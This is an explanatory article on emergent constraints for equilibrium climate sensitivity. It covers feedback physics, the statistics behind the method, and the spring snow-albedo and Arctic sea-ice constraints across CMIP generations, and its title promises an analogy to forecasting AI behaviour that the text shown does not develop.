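# Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity, and what they teach about forecasting AI behaviour from current models

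## What is climate sensitivity, and why do climate models disagree about it?

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet warms when atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Climate models' estimates of it differ by a factor of about three, and decades of improving the models have not closed the gap. An emergent constraint is a statistical method for narrowing the range. Researchers look across many models for a correlation between something measurable today and future warming, then use the real-world measurement to judge which part of the models' range is most credible. Some of these correlations have held up in newer models, but many have not. This record is relevant to AI because forecasting how future AI systems will behave from tests of current ones involves a similar kind of inference.

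### Forcing, feedback and the two measures of sensitivity

The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface, and in a stable climate it radiates the same amount back to space as heat. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes, so the planet gains more energy than it loses and warms until the two flows match again. Climate scientists call this initial imbalance the radiative forcing. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) puts the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre (W/m²). It is a chapter of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

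Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the global warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, once Earth's energy budget is back in balance. That takes many centuries, because the ocean absorbs about 91% of the extra energy and warms slowly. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for 70 years. The ocean is still far from equilibrium at that point, so TCR is lower than ECS. The IPCC chapter's best estimates are 1.8 °C for TCR and 3 °C for ECS.

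A warmer planet radiates more heat, and if nothing else changed, roughly 1 °C of warming would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. But warming also causes other changes, called feedbacks, that add to the warming or reduce it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Snow and sea ice retreat, exposing darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, and clouds shift, thin or thicken.

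Scientists sum up all these effects, including the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates, in one number, the feedback parameter λ (lambda). It is the net amount of additional energy, in W/m², that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. If F is the forcing, T the warming so far and N the imbalance that remains, then

N = F − λT

At equilibrium N is zero, so T = F / λ. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, that gives

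ECS = F / λ

Some papers, including the IPCC chapter, define the parameter with the opposite sign and put a minus in front of the fraction, which gives the same result.

Because λ is in the denominator, small differences in it change climate sensitivity a lot. Forster and colleagues estimate λ from the physics of individual feedbacks as 1.16, with a very likely range of 0.51 to 1.81. The values of λ below all lie inside that range, and the forcing is 3.93 W/m² throughout.

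| λ (W/m² per °C) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 |

Each row lowers λ by the same 0.3, but the resulting increase in ECS grows from about half a degree to well over one and a half. Two models whose values of λ differ by 0.3 W/m² per degree, which is tiny beside the 240 W/m² that flows through the system, can therefore give very different forecasts. This is also why high values of ECS have been harder to exclude than low ones.

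### Parameterisation and clouds

Climate models share most of their basic physics. They divide the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells, often around 100 km across, and solve equations for the movement of air, water and heat between them. Many important processes happen within a single cell and are too small for these equations to capture, so modellers approximate them with rules called parameterisations. One such rule might estimate what fraction of a cell is cloudy from the cell's average humidity.

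Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, a review of the field, stress that such rules often cannot be derived from first principles. Several versions are usually defensible, and modelling groups choose different ones, so their models warm by different amounts for the same rise in greenhouse gases. Groups can set different constants in the same rule or use rules of a different form. Researchers study the effect of the constants by running one model many times with altered values, and the effect of the rules' form by comparing models from different groups. Either set of runs is called an ensemble.

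Clouds cause most of the disagreement between models because they have such a large effect on the energy budget. They reflect sunlight, which cools the planet, and trap outgoing heat, which warms it. According to the IPCC chapter, the Earth without clouds would reflect 47 W/m² less sunlight and emit 28 W/m² more heat. Clouds therefore cool today's climate by a net 20 W/m² or so, about five times the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If that cooling weakened by 1.5% for each degree of warming, λ would fall by 0.3, the difference between one row of the table above and the next.

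No one can yet calculate the change in clouds to that precision. Forster and colleagues estimate an amplifying cloud feedback of 0.42 W/m² per degree, with a very likely range from −0.10 to 0.94. The width of that range is nearly as large as their central value of λ. Water vapour and the change in how temperature falls with height together add more to the warming than clouds do, but their combined effect varies much less between models.

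### The spread across model generations

Comparing models is only useful if they all run the same experiment. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised this for four decades (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). Modelling centres around the world run a common set of simulations with the same inputs and publish the output. Each phase of the project brings a new generation of models, and most research on emergent constraints draws on CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) reported in September that modellers had begun the first scenario runs for the next phase, CMIP7, in the spring and that initial results were due later in the year.

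The range of ECS widened between the last two completed generations of models. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, calculated ECS for every model with the necessary output. In CMIP5 models it ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C, with a mean of 3.3 °C. In the 27 CMIP6 models it ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, with a mean of 3.9 °C, and nine of them exceeded the CMIP5 maximum. After the researchers grouped related models together, the increase in spread was statistically significant but the increase in the mean was not.

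Zelinka and colleagues then split λ into its component feedbacks. Only cloud feedback had changed much from one generation to the next. It also varied more between models than any other feedback, and in both generations the models with the strongest amplifying cloud feedback tended to have the highest ECS. Most of the increase between generations came from low clouds outside the tropics. In the newer models, warming reduced the cover of these clouds more and brightened them less, so the surface absorbed more sunlight.

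The IPCC chapter attributes the higher sensitivity of some CMIP6 models, with medium confidence, to work meant to bring these same clouds closer to satellite observations. Modellers improved the match with the present climate, but the forecasts moved further apart, so a more realistic simulation of today's climate does not guarantee a better estimate of ECS.

Most models reproduce the global energy flows that satellites measure at the top of the atmosphere, but Forster and colleagues point out that some modelling groups adjust their models to fit those measurements. A match produced this way is weak evidence that a model's feedbacks are right.

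### Estimating an equilibrium from 150 years

Running a full climate model to equilibrium takes thousands of simulated years, which is more computing time than most groups can spare. Gregory, Ingram and colleagues (2004) proposed a now-standard shortcut in *A new method for diagnosing radiative forcing and climate sensitivity*. In its usual form, a modelling group abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide, holds it there and runs the model for 150 years. For each year, they plot the remaining energy imbalance N against the warming T.

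The points start at the top left, where the imbalance is large and the warming small, and move down to the right. If λ is constant, they should fall on the straight line N = F − λT, which meets the vertical axis at the forcing F and has a downward slope of λ. The line reaches N = 0 at the equilibrium warming for quadrupled carbon dioxide. Each doubling adds about the same forcing, so half that warming is the estimate of ECS.

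Gregory and colleagues first tried the method on a model with a simplified ocean 50 metres deep, which settles within about 20 years, so they could check the estimate directly. The regression gave a forcing of 7.0 W/m² and a λ of 0.99, which together imply about 7.1 °C of warming for a quadrupling of CO₂. The model settled at 7.18 °C.

The method worked less well on a version with a full ocean. The first 90 years after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide implied an ECS of 3.1 °C, but a much longer run of the same model at the same level implied 4.1 °C by the twelfth century. A line fitted to the later years alone implied about 5 °C, which the researchers considered a lower limit. The points had bent away from the original line, so λ was not constant.

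Part of the explanation is that feedbacks work at different speeds. *Multivariate Estimations of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity from Short Transient Warming Simulations* (2020) contrasts the almost immediate increase in heat radiation with the slower loss of ice and the still slower changes in ocean circulation. Different parts of the ocean surface also warm at different rates, and the clouds above them respond differently, so λ depends on the pattern of warming as well as its total. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. Dong et al. (2020) found that λ weakens over the course of the quadrupling run in the vast majority of CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. The sensitivity estimated from the full 150 years was on average 10% higher than that from the first 50 in CMIP5, and 7% higher in CMIP6.

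Estimates differ on how far the 150-year figure falls short of the true equilibrium. Williamson and colleagues cite a set of very long simulations in which the median shortfall was 17%. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, cite a figure of 6%. Their figure also allows for the difference between quadrupling and doubling carbon dioxide, which probably explains some of the gap. Researchers also prepare the model output differently before they fit the line. Zehrung, King and colleagues (2025), in *Standardising the “Gregory method” for calculating equilibrium climate sensitivity*, complain that papers often do not explain these choices, which makes the results hard to replicate.

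The regression gives an "effective" climate sensitivity, though most of the literature calls it ECS. The CMIP5 and CMIP6 ranges above are effective values, so an emergent constraint fitted to them predicts the 150-year estimate. Estimating the true equilibrium sensitivity requires a correction of uncertain size.

### Why nobody can score a climate forecast, and what emergent constraints offer instead

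Weather forecasters have a reliable way to settle disagreements between models. In an example from Williamson and colleagues, several models with different parameterisations each predict a hurricane's track and strength, and within days forecasters can see which came closest. After enough storms, they know which parameterisations work better and rebuild the models around them. This cycle has greatly improved weather prediction over about seven decades.

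Long-range climate forecasts cannot be repeatedly checked against what happens, because there is only one Earth and policymakers need the forecast before the future arrives. ECS is even harder to check, since it describes a planet that has spent centuries adjusting to a fixed level of carbon dioxide. Because the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice interact, fixing one part of a model can also make another worse, sometimes for reasons that modellers cannot easily trace. Without a way to score the models, one option is to treat them all as equally plausible, which climate scientists call "model democracy", but that leaves the full threefold range in place.

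An emergent constraint replaces the missing score with a test on something that people can observe now. It involves two quantities. The observable, X, is a feature of the current climate that varies from model to model and that scientists can also measure in the real world. The target, Y, is the future response they want to know, such as ECS. Researchers calculate X and Y in every model of an ensemble, plot one point per model and fit a line or curve f through the points:

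Y = f(X) + ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the distance between a given model and the fitted line. If the points lie close to the line, the ensemble shows an emergent relationship. It is called "emergent" because each model supplies only one point, so the relationship appears only when many models are compared. Researchers then measure X in the real world and use the line to find the corresponding value of Y. The emergent relationship and the measurement together make up the emergent constraint.

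The result is useful only if the models differ widely in X and the uncertainty in the real measurement is small compared with that spread. There also has to be some reason to think that the real climate follows the relationship, since the line describes only how models differ from each other. Schlund and colleagues regard a physical mechanism linking X to Y as a crucial prerequisite. With a great many possible observables and only a few dozen models, some strong correlations will turn up by chance.

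Schlund and colleagues credit the original applications of emergent constraints to two papers. Allen and Ingram applied the idea to the global water cycle in 2002, and in 2006 Hall and Qu used the retreat of snow each spring to predict how much snow loss would add to future warming. Neither paper was about ECS, but researchers soon turned to that more important target. By 2020 Schlund and colleagues could test eleven published constraints on ECS, ten of which relied directly or indirectly on clouds.

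## How is a correlation across models turned into a range for the real climate?

Almost all published emergent constraints use a version of the same calculation, which combines the line fitted across the models with the real-world measurement to produce a probability distribution for the real ECS. Researchers usually report the distribution's centre and a 66% range, which has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold. The formulas below follow Schlund and colleagues.

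As an invented example, suppose that 20 climate models each give a value for the observable X, in arbitrary units, and a value for ECS. Across the models, X averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and ECS averages 3.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. The correlation r between the two is 0.7, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scientists measure X in the real world as 11, with a standard error of 0.5.

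Without the measurement, the models alone would give an ECS of 3.2 ± 0.76 °C, or 2.4 to 4.0 °C. (In a normal distribution, the 66% range extends about 0.95 standard deviations either side of the centre.)

### Fitting the line

Call the observable in model m x_m and its ECS y_m. With ECS on the vertical axis, the method of least squares finds the line

ŷ = a + bx

that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope b equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so here it is 0.7 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.28. Models whose X is one unit higher have, on average, an ECS 0.28 °C higher. The line always passes through the average of the points, which makes the intercept a = 3.2 − 0.28 × 10 = 0.4. At the measured X of 11, it gives an ECS of 3.48 °C.

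The residual error s measures the models' scatter around the line:

s² = Σ(y_m − ŷ_m)² / (M − 2)

M is the number of models. Dividing the sum by M − 2 corrects for fitting the slope and intercept to these same points, which makes the scatter look smaller than it is. In the example, s is 0.59 °C.

### Predicting one new case

The residual error understates the uncertainty of a prediction, because 20 models cannot fix the position of the line exactly. The prediction error σ at a given x includes that uncertainty:

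σ²(x) = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_m − x̄)²]

Here x̄ is the average X across the models. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line. The 1/M allows for error in the line's height, and the last fraction allows for error in its slope, which matters more the further x is from the average. At X = 11 the three terms are 1, 0.05 and 0.013, so the prediction error is 0.61 °C, only slightly more than s.

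If the real X had been 16, three standard deviations above the models' average, the prediction error would have been 0.72 °C. Even that figure assumes the line stays straight where there are hardly any models.

Without the 1, the error at X = 11 would be only 0.15 °C, which is the uncertainty in the average ECS of a large group of models that all have an X of 11. The real climate is a single case, so the standard method assigns it the full scatter of a single model.

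### Adding the measurement error

The true X could be somewhat above or below 11. Schlund and colleagues treat the measurement error as normally distributed and combine it with the prediction error in an integral:

P(y | x₀) = ∫ P(y | x) P(x | x₀) dx

In this formula, x₀ is the measured value and x is a possible true value. For each x, the line and its prediction error give a distribution of ECS, P(y | x). The calculation weights each distribution by the probability of that x given the measurement, P(x | x₀), and adds them up.

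With a straight line and normal errors, the integral is nearly the same as adding two variances. The slope converts an error of 0.5 in X into one of 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 °C in ECS. The total standard deviation is therefore √(0.61² + 0.14²), or 0.63 °C, and the 66% range is about ±0.6 °C.

The constrained estimate is 3.5 ± 0.6 °C, or 2.9 to 4.1 °C. This range is 22% narrower than the one from the models alone. Its lower end is nearly half a degree higher and its upper end a tenth of a degree higher.

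### How strong does the correlation have to be?

Even a fairly high correlation narrows the range less than one might expect. The variance of ECS across the models has two parts, one that the line accounts for and one that remains as scatter around it. The part on the line is b² times the variance of X. Since b is r times the ratio of the standard deviations, this comes to r² times the variance of ECS. The scatter is what remains, 1 − r² of the variance. Taking the square root gives the factor by which the standard deviation shrinks:

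remaining spread / original spread = √(1 − r²)

This is a best case, since it assumes a perfect measurement and enough models to fix the line exactly.

| Correlation r | Largest possible narrowing of the range |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.87 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 69% |

Halving the range takes a correlation of about 0.87. In the example, the correlation of 0.7 could have narrowed the range by 29%, but the measurement error and the small number of models reduced the narrowing to 22%.

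Bowman, Cressie and colleagues (2018), in *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints*, extended the rule to imperfect measurements. They define a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, as the variance of X across the models divided by the variance of the measurement error. The factor then becomes

√(1 − r² / (1 + 1/SNR))

The worked example was the effect of warming on the reflectivity of snow-covered land. Across 25 CMIP5 models, the correlation between this effect and the measured quantity, X, was 0.86, and the spread of X was about six times the measurement error. The constraint cut the uncertainty in the effect nearly in half. If the measurement error had been as large as the spread of X across models, the same correlation would have cut the uncertainty by only about a fifth.

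A statistically significant correlation may still narrow the range only slightly. Schlund and colleagues test significance with the statistic t = r√(M − 2) / √(1 − r²). For 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, t is about 2.4. If X and ECS were unrelated and the researchers had tested only one observable, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about one time in 40. Yet a correlation of 0.5 could narrow the range by at most 13%. Of the eleven published constraints that Schlund and colleagues recalculated, the most significant in CMIP5 used an index of how strongly air mixes in the lower tropical atmosphere. Its r² was 0.41, so it could narrow the models' range by at most 23%.

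### What the calculation takes for granted

The first assumption is that the relationship is a straight line. Williamson and colleagues point out that if it is curved, the range can be considerably too wide or too narrow, depending on whether the measurement falls on a steep or a shallow part of the curve. Fitting a curve means estimating more parameters, and a few dozen models may not be enough to do that well.

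The formulas also treat the models as independent. Schlund and colleagues make this assumption but acknowledge that it is false because modelling groups share code, which makes the effective number of models smaller than M.

X must be measured well in the models as well as in the real world. A model's climate fluctuates by chance from decade to decade, so a short simulation gives a noisy value of its X. This noise flattens the fitted line, which statisticians call regression dilution. If a fifth of the variance of X in the example were noise, the underlying slope would be 0.35 instead of 0.28. Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging several runs of each model. Ignoring these fluctuations can bias the forecasts, according to *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017). Different real-world datasets can also give different values of X. Schlund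 and colleagues used a single combination of datasets for each constraint, so they expect their ranges to be too narrow.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. The calculation treats the Earth as a 21st model in the example, with the same line and the same scatter as the others. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that nothing known about the Earth, apart from its value of X, gives reason to expect its ECS to behave differently from a model's. Williamson and Sansom (2019) argue in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* that the standard range is too narrow if researchers can name even one process that all the models omit.

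### The prior behind the standard range

The real ECS is a single fixed number, so reading a 66% range for it as a probability means treating probability as a degree of belief. This requires Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior (a distribution of beliefs before seeing the evidence) and updates it with the data. The standard calculation does not mention a prior, but Williamson and Sansom show that it matches a Bayesian calculation whose priors treat every slope, every intercept and every true value of X as equally plausible.

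They call the prior on the slope and intercept "preposterous", since anyone who works with climate models has some idea of how large these should be. The prior may do little harm in practice. For a published constraint based on year-to-year temperature variability, they replaced the flat prior on X with a broad one centred near the models' values, which moved the 66% range only from 2.20–3.38 °C to 2.19–3.41 °C. More realistic priors for the slope and intercept also barely changed the result.

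The prior on ECS itself matters more. Schlund and colleagues note that because X and ECS are linearly related in this method, a flat prior on one implies a flat prior on the other. An ECS near 8 °C is then treated as no less plausible beforehand than one near 4 °C. A broad prior on the underlying physical processes would have given somewhat lower estimates. They kept the flat prior for simplicity, because they were comparing CMIP5 with CMIP6 and the prior makes little difference to that comparison.

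Even with a flat prior, the result depends on the ensemble. If X and ECS were uncorrelated, the least-squares line would be horizontal, and the method would return the models' average ECS and roughly their spread, whatever the measured X. A weak correlation also pulls the estimate towards the models' average.

### Which variable goes on which axis

This pull depends on the direction of the regression. The standard method predicts ECS from X, but one can also fit a line that predicts X from ECS and then find the values of ECS that would make the measured X likely. The two lines differ unless the correlation is perfect, because one minimises the scatter in ECS and the other minimises the scatter in X.

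For the 20 invented models, the reversed line is X = 4.4 + 1.75 × ECS. An X of 11 corresponds to an ECS of 3.8 °C, compared with 3.5 °C from the standard line. If we use a flat prior on ECS and treat the reversed line as exact, the 66% range is about ±0.85 °C, which is wider than the range from the models before anyone measured X.

The two answers differ because the reversed regression leaves out the models' distribution of ECS. Using that distribution as the prior (normal, with mean 3.2 °C and standard deviation 0.8 °C) brings the estimate back to 3.5 °C. The table compares the options for the same 20 models and measurement. The "broad" prior peaks at 2.5 °C and has a long tail towards high values.

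| Method | Prior on ECS | Best estimate (°C) | 66% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | none | 3.2 | 2.4–4.0 |
| Standard: predict ECS from X | flat | 3.5 | 2.9–4.1 |
| Reversed: predict X from ECS | flat | 3.8 | 2.9–4.6 |
| Reversed: predict X from ECS | broad | 3.6 | 2.8–4.4 |
| Reversed: predict X from ECS | the models' own distribution | 3.5 | 2.9–4.0 |

The lower end barely changes, but the upper end varies by more than half a degree, and high values of ECS matter most for judging the risk of severe warming.

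### Bayesian and hierarchical versions

Bowman and colleagues' hierarchical framework, which gives the last row of the table, has separate linked layers for the measurement, the true present climate and the future climate. Its prior is the distribution of the models. The framework first combines this prior with the measurement to estimate the true X. If the measurement is noisy, the estimate is slightly closer to the models' average than the measured value is. The framework then uses that estimate to update the forecast.

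Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, object that regressing ECS on the observable treats the ensemble as a credible forecast before considering the observations. It also makes it hard for the result to fall far outside the models' range, even when the measurement does. They prefer to regress the observable on ECS, with a prior on ECS that does not depend on the ensemble.

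Their X was the cooling of the tropics at the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, roughly 20,000 years ago. In the first stage they fitted a line that predicts this cooling from a model's ECS. They based the priors for the line's slope and intercept on simple physics, which suggests that the tropical cooling should be roughly as large as the global warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and that a model with no sensitivity to carbon dioxide should show little cooling. In the second stage they used the line and an estimate of the real cooling, 2.2 ± 0.7 °C (a 90% range), to update the broad prior on ECS in the table above.

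They compared the methods on two generations of models from a project that simulates past climates. ECS and tropical cooling had a reasonably strong correlation in the older generation and no correlation in the newer one. The ranges below are 90% ranges for ECS, in °C.

| Models | Reversed regression, broad prior | Standard least squares | Bowman and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 older models | 1.0–4.5 | 1.0–4.5 | 1.8–4.1 |
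| All 14 models | 0.7–4.8 | 1.4–4.6 | 2.2–4.2 |
| 7 newer models | 0.7–5.5 | 1.3–5.6 | not calculated |

Adding the newer models weakened the correlation, and with it the evidence about ECS. The reversed regression gave a wider range, as it should. The other two methods gave narrower ranges, because both depend on the spread of the ensemble and the larger ensemble was more tightly clustered. Renoult and colleagues describe the tight ranges from least squares, particularly at the lower end, as an artefact of the method when the correlation is weak. The journal has attached a corrigendum to the paper, so the exact limits may not be final.

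A weakness of Renoult and colleagues' method is that the prior matters more as the correlation gets weaker. Using all 14 models, a flat prior between 0 and 10 °C raised the upper end of the range from 4.8 to 5.4 °C. The method's advantage is that readers can see the prior and replace it. Renoult and colleagues do not claim that their ranges are closer to the truth than those from least squares.

A separate prior also lets researchers combine constraints by using the result of one as the prior for the next. Renoult and colleagues did this with the ice age and a warm period about three million years ago. Using only the latest version of each model, the two periods gave 90% ranges of 0.7–5.2 °C and 0.4–4.5 °C, and the combination gave 0.8–4.0 °C. Combining constraints this way is valid only if their errors are independent, which is doubtful where the same models appear in both ensembles.

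None of these changes deals with the assumption that the Earth behaves like another model, and Renoult and colleagues kept it for most of their results. Williamson and Sansom relax it by adding another layer, in which the real climate has its own slope and scatter, centred on the models' values but free to differ from them. This widens the range. How far they may differ depends on how confident researchers are in the physical argument for the relationship. Williamson and Sansom advise against using the procedure at all for a constraint found only by searching the ensemble for correlations, with no physical argument behind it.

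## Why does spring snowmelt predict snow's effect on future warming?

The emergent constraint with the clearest physical argument uses the melting of snow each spring to predict how much the loss of snow on northern land will add to future warming. Spring melt is the same process on a shorter timescale. The relationship first appeared in CMIP3 models and has held in both generations since.

### Snow albedo feedback

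Snow reflects much more sunlight than soil or forest, so when warming melts it, the exposed ground absorbs more sunlight. That warms the air further and melts more snow. This process is called the snow albedo feedback, where albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. It matters most in spring, when snow still covers large areas and the sun is already strong.

Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, expressed its strength as the extra sunlight absorbed for each degree of warming, which is the product of three factors:

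strength = I × k × (−Δα / ΔT)

I is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere. Δα / ΔT is the change in the land's albedo per degree of warming, which is negative because warming darkens the land. The factor k converts a change in the land's albedo into a change in the planet's albedo as seen from space. It is about one half because the atmosphere absorbs or scatters some of the light on its way down and back up.

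If I is 350 W/m², a round number for illustration, and albedo falls by 0.87 percentage points per degree of local warming, the land and the air above it absorb about 350 × 0.5 × 0.0087 = 1.5 W/m² more per degree.

In most models k was within 10% of the same value, since it depends mainly on how clear air absorbs and scatters sunlight, which the models calculate in similar ways. But Δα / ΔT varied by a factor of three across the models, so Hall and Qu focused on it.

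### Two measurements in each model

Hall and Qu used the 17 CMIP3 models that had complete output from a scenario in which greenhouse gases rise until 2100 and then stay constant until 2200. For each model, they calculated Δα / ΔT twice over land north of 30°N.

The observable, X, was the seasonal drop in albedo from April to May divided by the rise in temperature, using the model's average for each month in the 20th century. The target, Y, was the change in albedo from April in the 20th century to April in the 22nd, divided by the change in temperature over the same period.

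Across the 17 models, the r² between X and Y was 0.92. By the formula in the previous section, a correlation that strong could narrow the range of Y by up to 72%. The slope was nearly one, so a model whose albedo fell by 1 percentage point per degree of warming between April and May lost about the same amount per degree over two centuries.

Hall and Qu estimated the real-world value of X by combining nearly 20 years of satellite albedo measurements with a temperature record that blends observations and a weather model. Only three models came very close to the observed range. Eleven had a feedback that was significantly too weak, and three had one that was too strong by no more than 20%.

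Hall and Qu warned that this comparison might be too harsh on the models. The satellite instruments measured reflected light in a single visible band, and converting that to an albedo for all sunlight required an assumption about how reflectivity varies with wavelength. They could estimate the statistical error from the short record but not the error from this conversion. Still, the satellite figure for the April-to-May drop in albedo would have to be twice the true one for the models with the weakest feedback to be right.

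### Why a season can stand in for a century

A short-term response is a good guide to a long-term one if the system adjusts quickly. Williamson and colleagues show this with a simple equation for a quantity V, such as snow cover, that drifts back towards equilibrium after a disturbance:

dV/dt + V/τ = μz

Here z is the outside influence, such as temperature, and μ is how strongly it pushes on V. The response time τ (tau) sets how long V takes to adjust. V and z are both departures from their normal values. If z changes and stays at its new value, V eventually settles at τμz, so the long-term sensitivity is τμ. If z instead rises and falls once a year, V never fully catches up. The ratio of the seasonal swing in V to the swing in z is then τμ / √(1 + (2πτ)²), with τ in years. The long-term sensitivity is therefore

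seasonal ratio × √(1 + (2πτ)²)

The response times below are illustrative.

| Response time τ | Long-term sensitivity ÷ seasonal ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 6.4 |
| 10 years | 63 |

For a quantity that adjusts in two weeks, the seasonal ratio almost equals the long-term sensitivity. For slower quantities the ratio is far too small, and the correction depends on the adjustment time τ, which may differ between models. Snow is one of the fast quantities in the table. Hall and Qu concluded that the snowpack in every simulation responds quickly enough for its spring retreat to resemble its retreat under century-scale warming, which would explain the slope of nearly one.

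A fast response explains why X and Y match within a model, but not why models differ from one another. Most of that difference comes from how bright each model makes snow-covered land. In CMIP5 models, the average albedo of such land ranged from 0.39 to 0.75. If the same land has an albedo of 0.2 without snow, losing the snow would lower albedo by 0.19 in the darkest model and by 0.55 in the brightest. The brightness of the snow affects both the April-to-May change and the change over two centuries.

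Snow also darkens as it warms, before it disappears. Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Using models and satellite observations*, cite an earlier estimate that, in models, 80% of the feedback comes from the contrast between snow-covered and snow-free land and 20% from this darkening.

### The relationship in CMIP5 and CMIP6

The two researchers later repeated the calculation on 25 CMIP5 models, with newer satellite data for 2001 to 2012. The correlation was 0.86, the same as in Bowman and colleagues' example and somewhat lower than in CMIP3. The slope was 1.11 and the intercept was 0.05 percentage points per degree. An exact match between X and Y would give a slope of one and an intercept of zero, and neither estimate differed significantly from those values.

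Satellites measured a seasonal albedo loss of 0.87 percentage points per degree, with a range of 0.78 to 0.96. Putting 0.87 into the line fitted across the models gives a future loss of 0.92. Assuming that the future loss equals the seasonal one gives 0.87, so the forecast depends very little on how the line is fitted.

The CMIP5 models' average feedback was close to the observed one, whereas the feedback in most CMIP3 models had seemed too weak. Both the models and the satellite data had changed, so the closer match does not necessarily mean that the models had improved. Individual models still had large errors. The seasonal loss of albedo was about 50% too large in two models and about 50% too small in three.

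CMIP6 provided another out-of-sample test, on models with higher average climate sensitivity. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found the snow relationship as strong as in earlier generations. Modelling centres reuse code between generations, so the test was not fully independent. Many other constraints nevertheless did much worse on the same models.

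### The sea-ice version

Sea ice also retreats every summer, so researchers tried the same approach in the Arctic. In CMIP5 models, the albedo feedback calculated from the retreat between May and August correlated at 0.76 with the feedback over the coming decades. A correlation of that size could narrow the range of projected feedbacks by at most 35%.

Williamson and colleagues also report that the relationship begins to break down in the second half of this century, when most models have an ice-free Arctic in summer. After that, there is no summer ice left to melt, so the present-day seasonal cycle is no longer a guide.

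In CMIP6 the sea-ice relationship was still present but slightly weaker. Slides on the same work by Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2020) link the weakening to larger errors in the thickness of the models' historical sea ice. Thickness matters because warming must thin thick ice before it can expose much water.

*Comparing seasonal cycle and trend-based emergent constraints* (Thackeray and Hall, 2024) tested four observables using 41 models from both generations. Two observables were based on the seasonal cycle and two on trends since the early 1980s. The original seasonal observable gave a mid-century summer feedback over the Arctic of 5.2 ± 0.8 W/m² per degree, compared with 5.1 ± 1.0 from the models alone. Combining all four observables reduced the spread by 24%.

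To get the seasonal result, Thackeray and Hall excluded models whose August ice averaged less than 0.6 metres thick. Ice that thin is unrealistic, so there is a physical reason to exclude those models. But Thackeray and Hall already knew from CMIP5 that the exclusion strengthened the correlation, so the result is weaker evidence than the snow constraint, which needed no such filter.

### How much the snow constraint tells us

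The snow constraint covers one feedback over northern land. Hall and Qu say this feedback may account for nearly half of the simulated warming in large parts of the northern continents. The feedback's effect on global warming is small.

In CMIP5 models, the strength of the snow feedback ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 W/m² per degree and averaged 0.08. If the IPCC's central λ of 1.16 includes an average snow feedback, replacing it with the weakest in the ensemble gives an ECS of 3.2 °C, and the strongest gives 3.6 °C. Even a perfect snow constraint could therefore remove only about 0.4 °C of the 2.1 to 4.7 °C spread in the same generation of models.

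### Why the models still disagree

Hall and Qu expected the constraint to improve the models. Early results linked each model's feedback to the albedo it prescribed for deep snow. Errors in that albedo seemed easy for modellers to find and fix, and if they did, the models' forecasts would converge too.

Williamson and colleagues report that models' forecasts of the feedback differ nearly threefold and that their seasonal values have not meaningfully converged since 2006. Thackeray and colleagues found the spread largely unchanged from CMIP5 to CMIP6. Many models had improved, particularly for sea ice, but a few outliers that simulated snow cover, surface albedo or ice thickness poorly kept the range wide.

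Part of the explanation is that the error is harder to fix than it first seemed. Trees hide the snow beneath them, so the brightness of a snowy forest in a model depends as much on the vegetation as on the snow. *Investigating the spread of surface albedo in snow covered forests* compares CMIP5 models with satellite data and finds that some make northern forests too bright in winter because they have the wrong types of plants and miscalculate leaf area. Correcting these errors means reworking the land model, which also affects its evaporation and carbon uptake.

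Modelling groups may also have had little incentive, given the small effect on global sensitivity. None of these studies tested which reason mattered more.

The persistent spread at least let researchers retest the relationship in each generation of models. Williamson and colleagues worried that groups might adjust their models to match a published constraint, which would leave too little variation for such a test and could lock in any mistake, though they had not seen this happen.

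### What makes a constraint credible

A strong correlation is not enough to confirm an emergent constraint. *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2019) mainly requires a verified mechanism and success in out-of-sample tests.

Scientists working on cloud feedbacks have suggested a similar three-level scale. A "potential" constraint is only a statistical relationship. A "promising" one also has a specific physical explanation, and a "confirmed" one has evidence that the explanation is correct.

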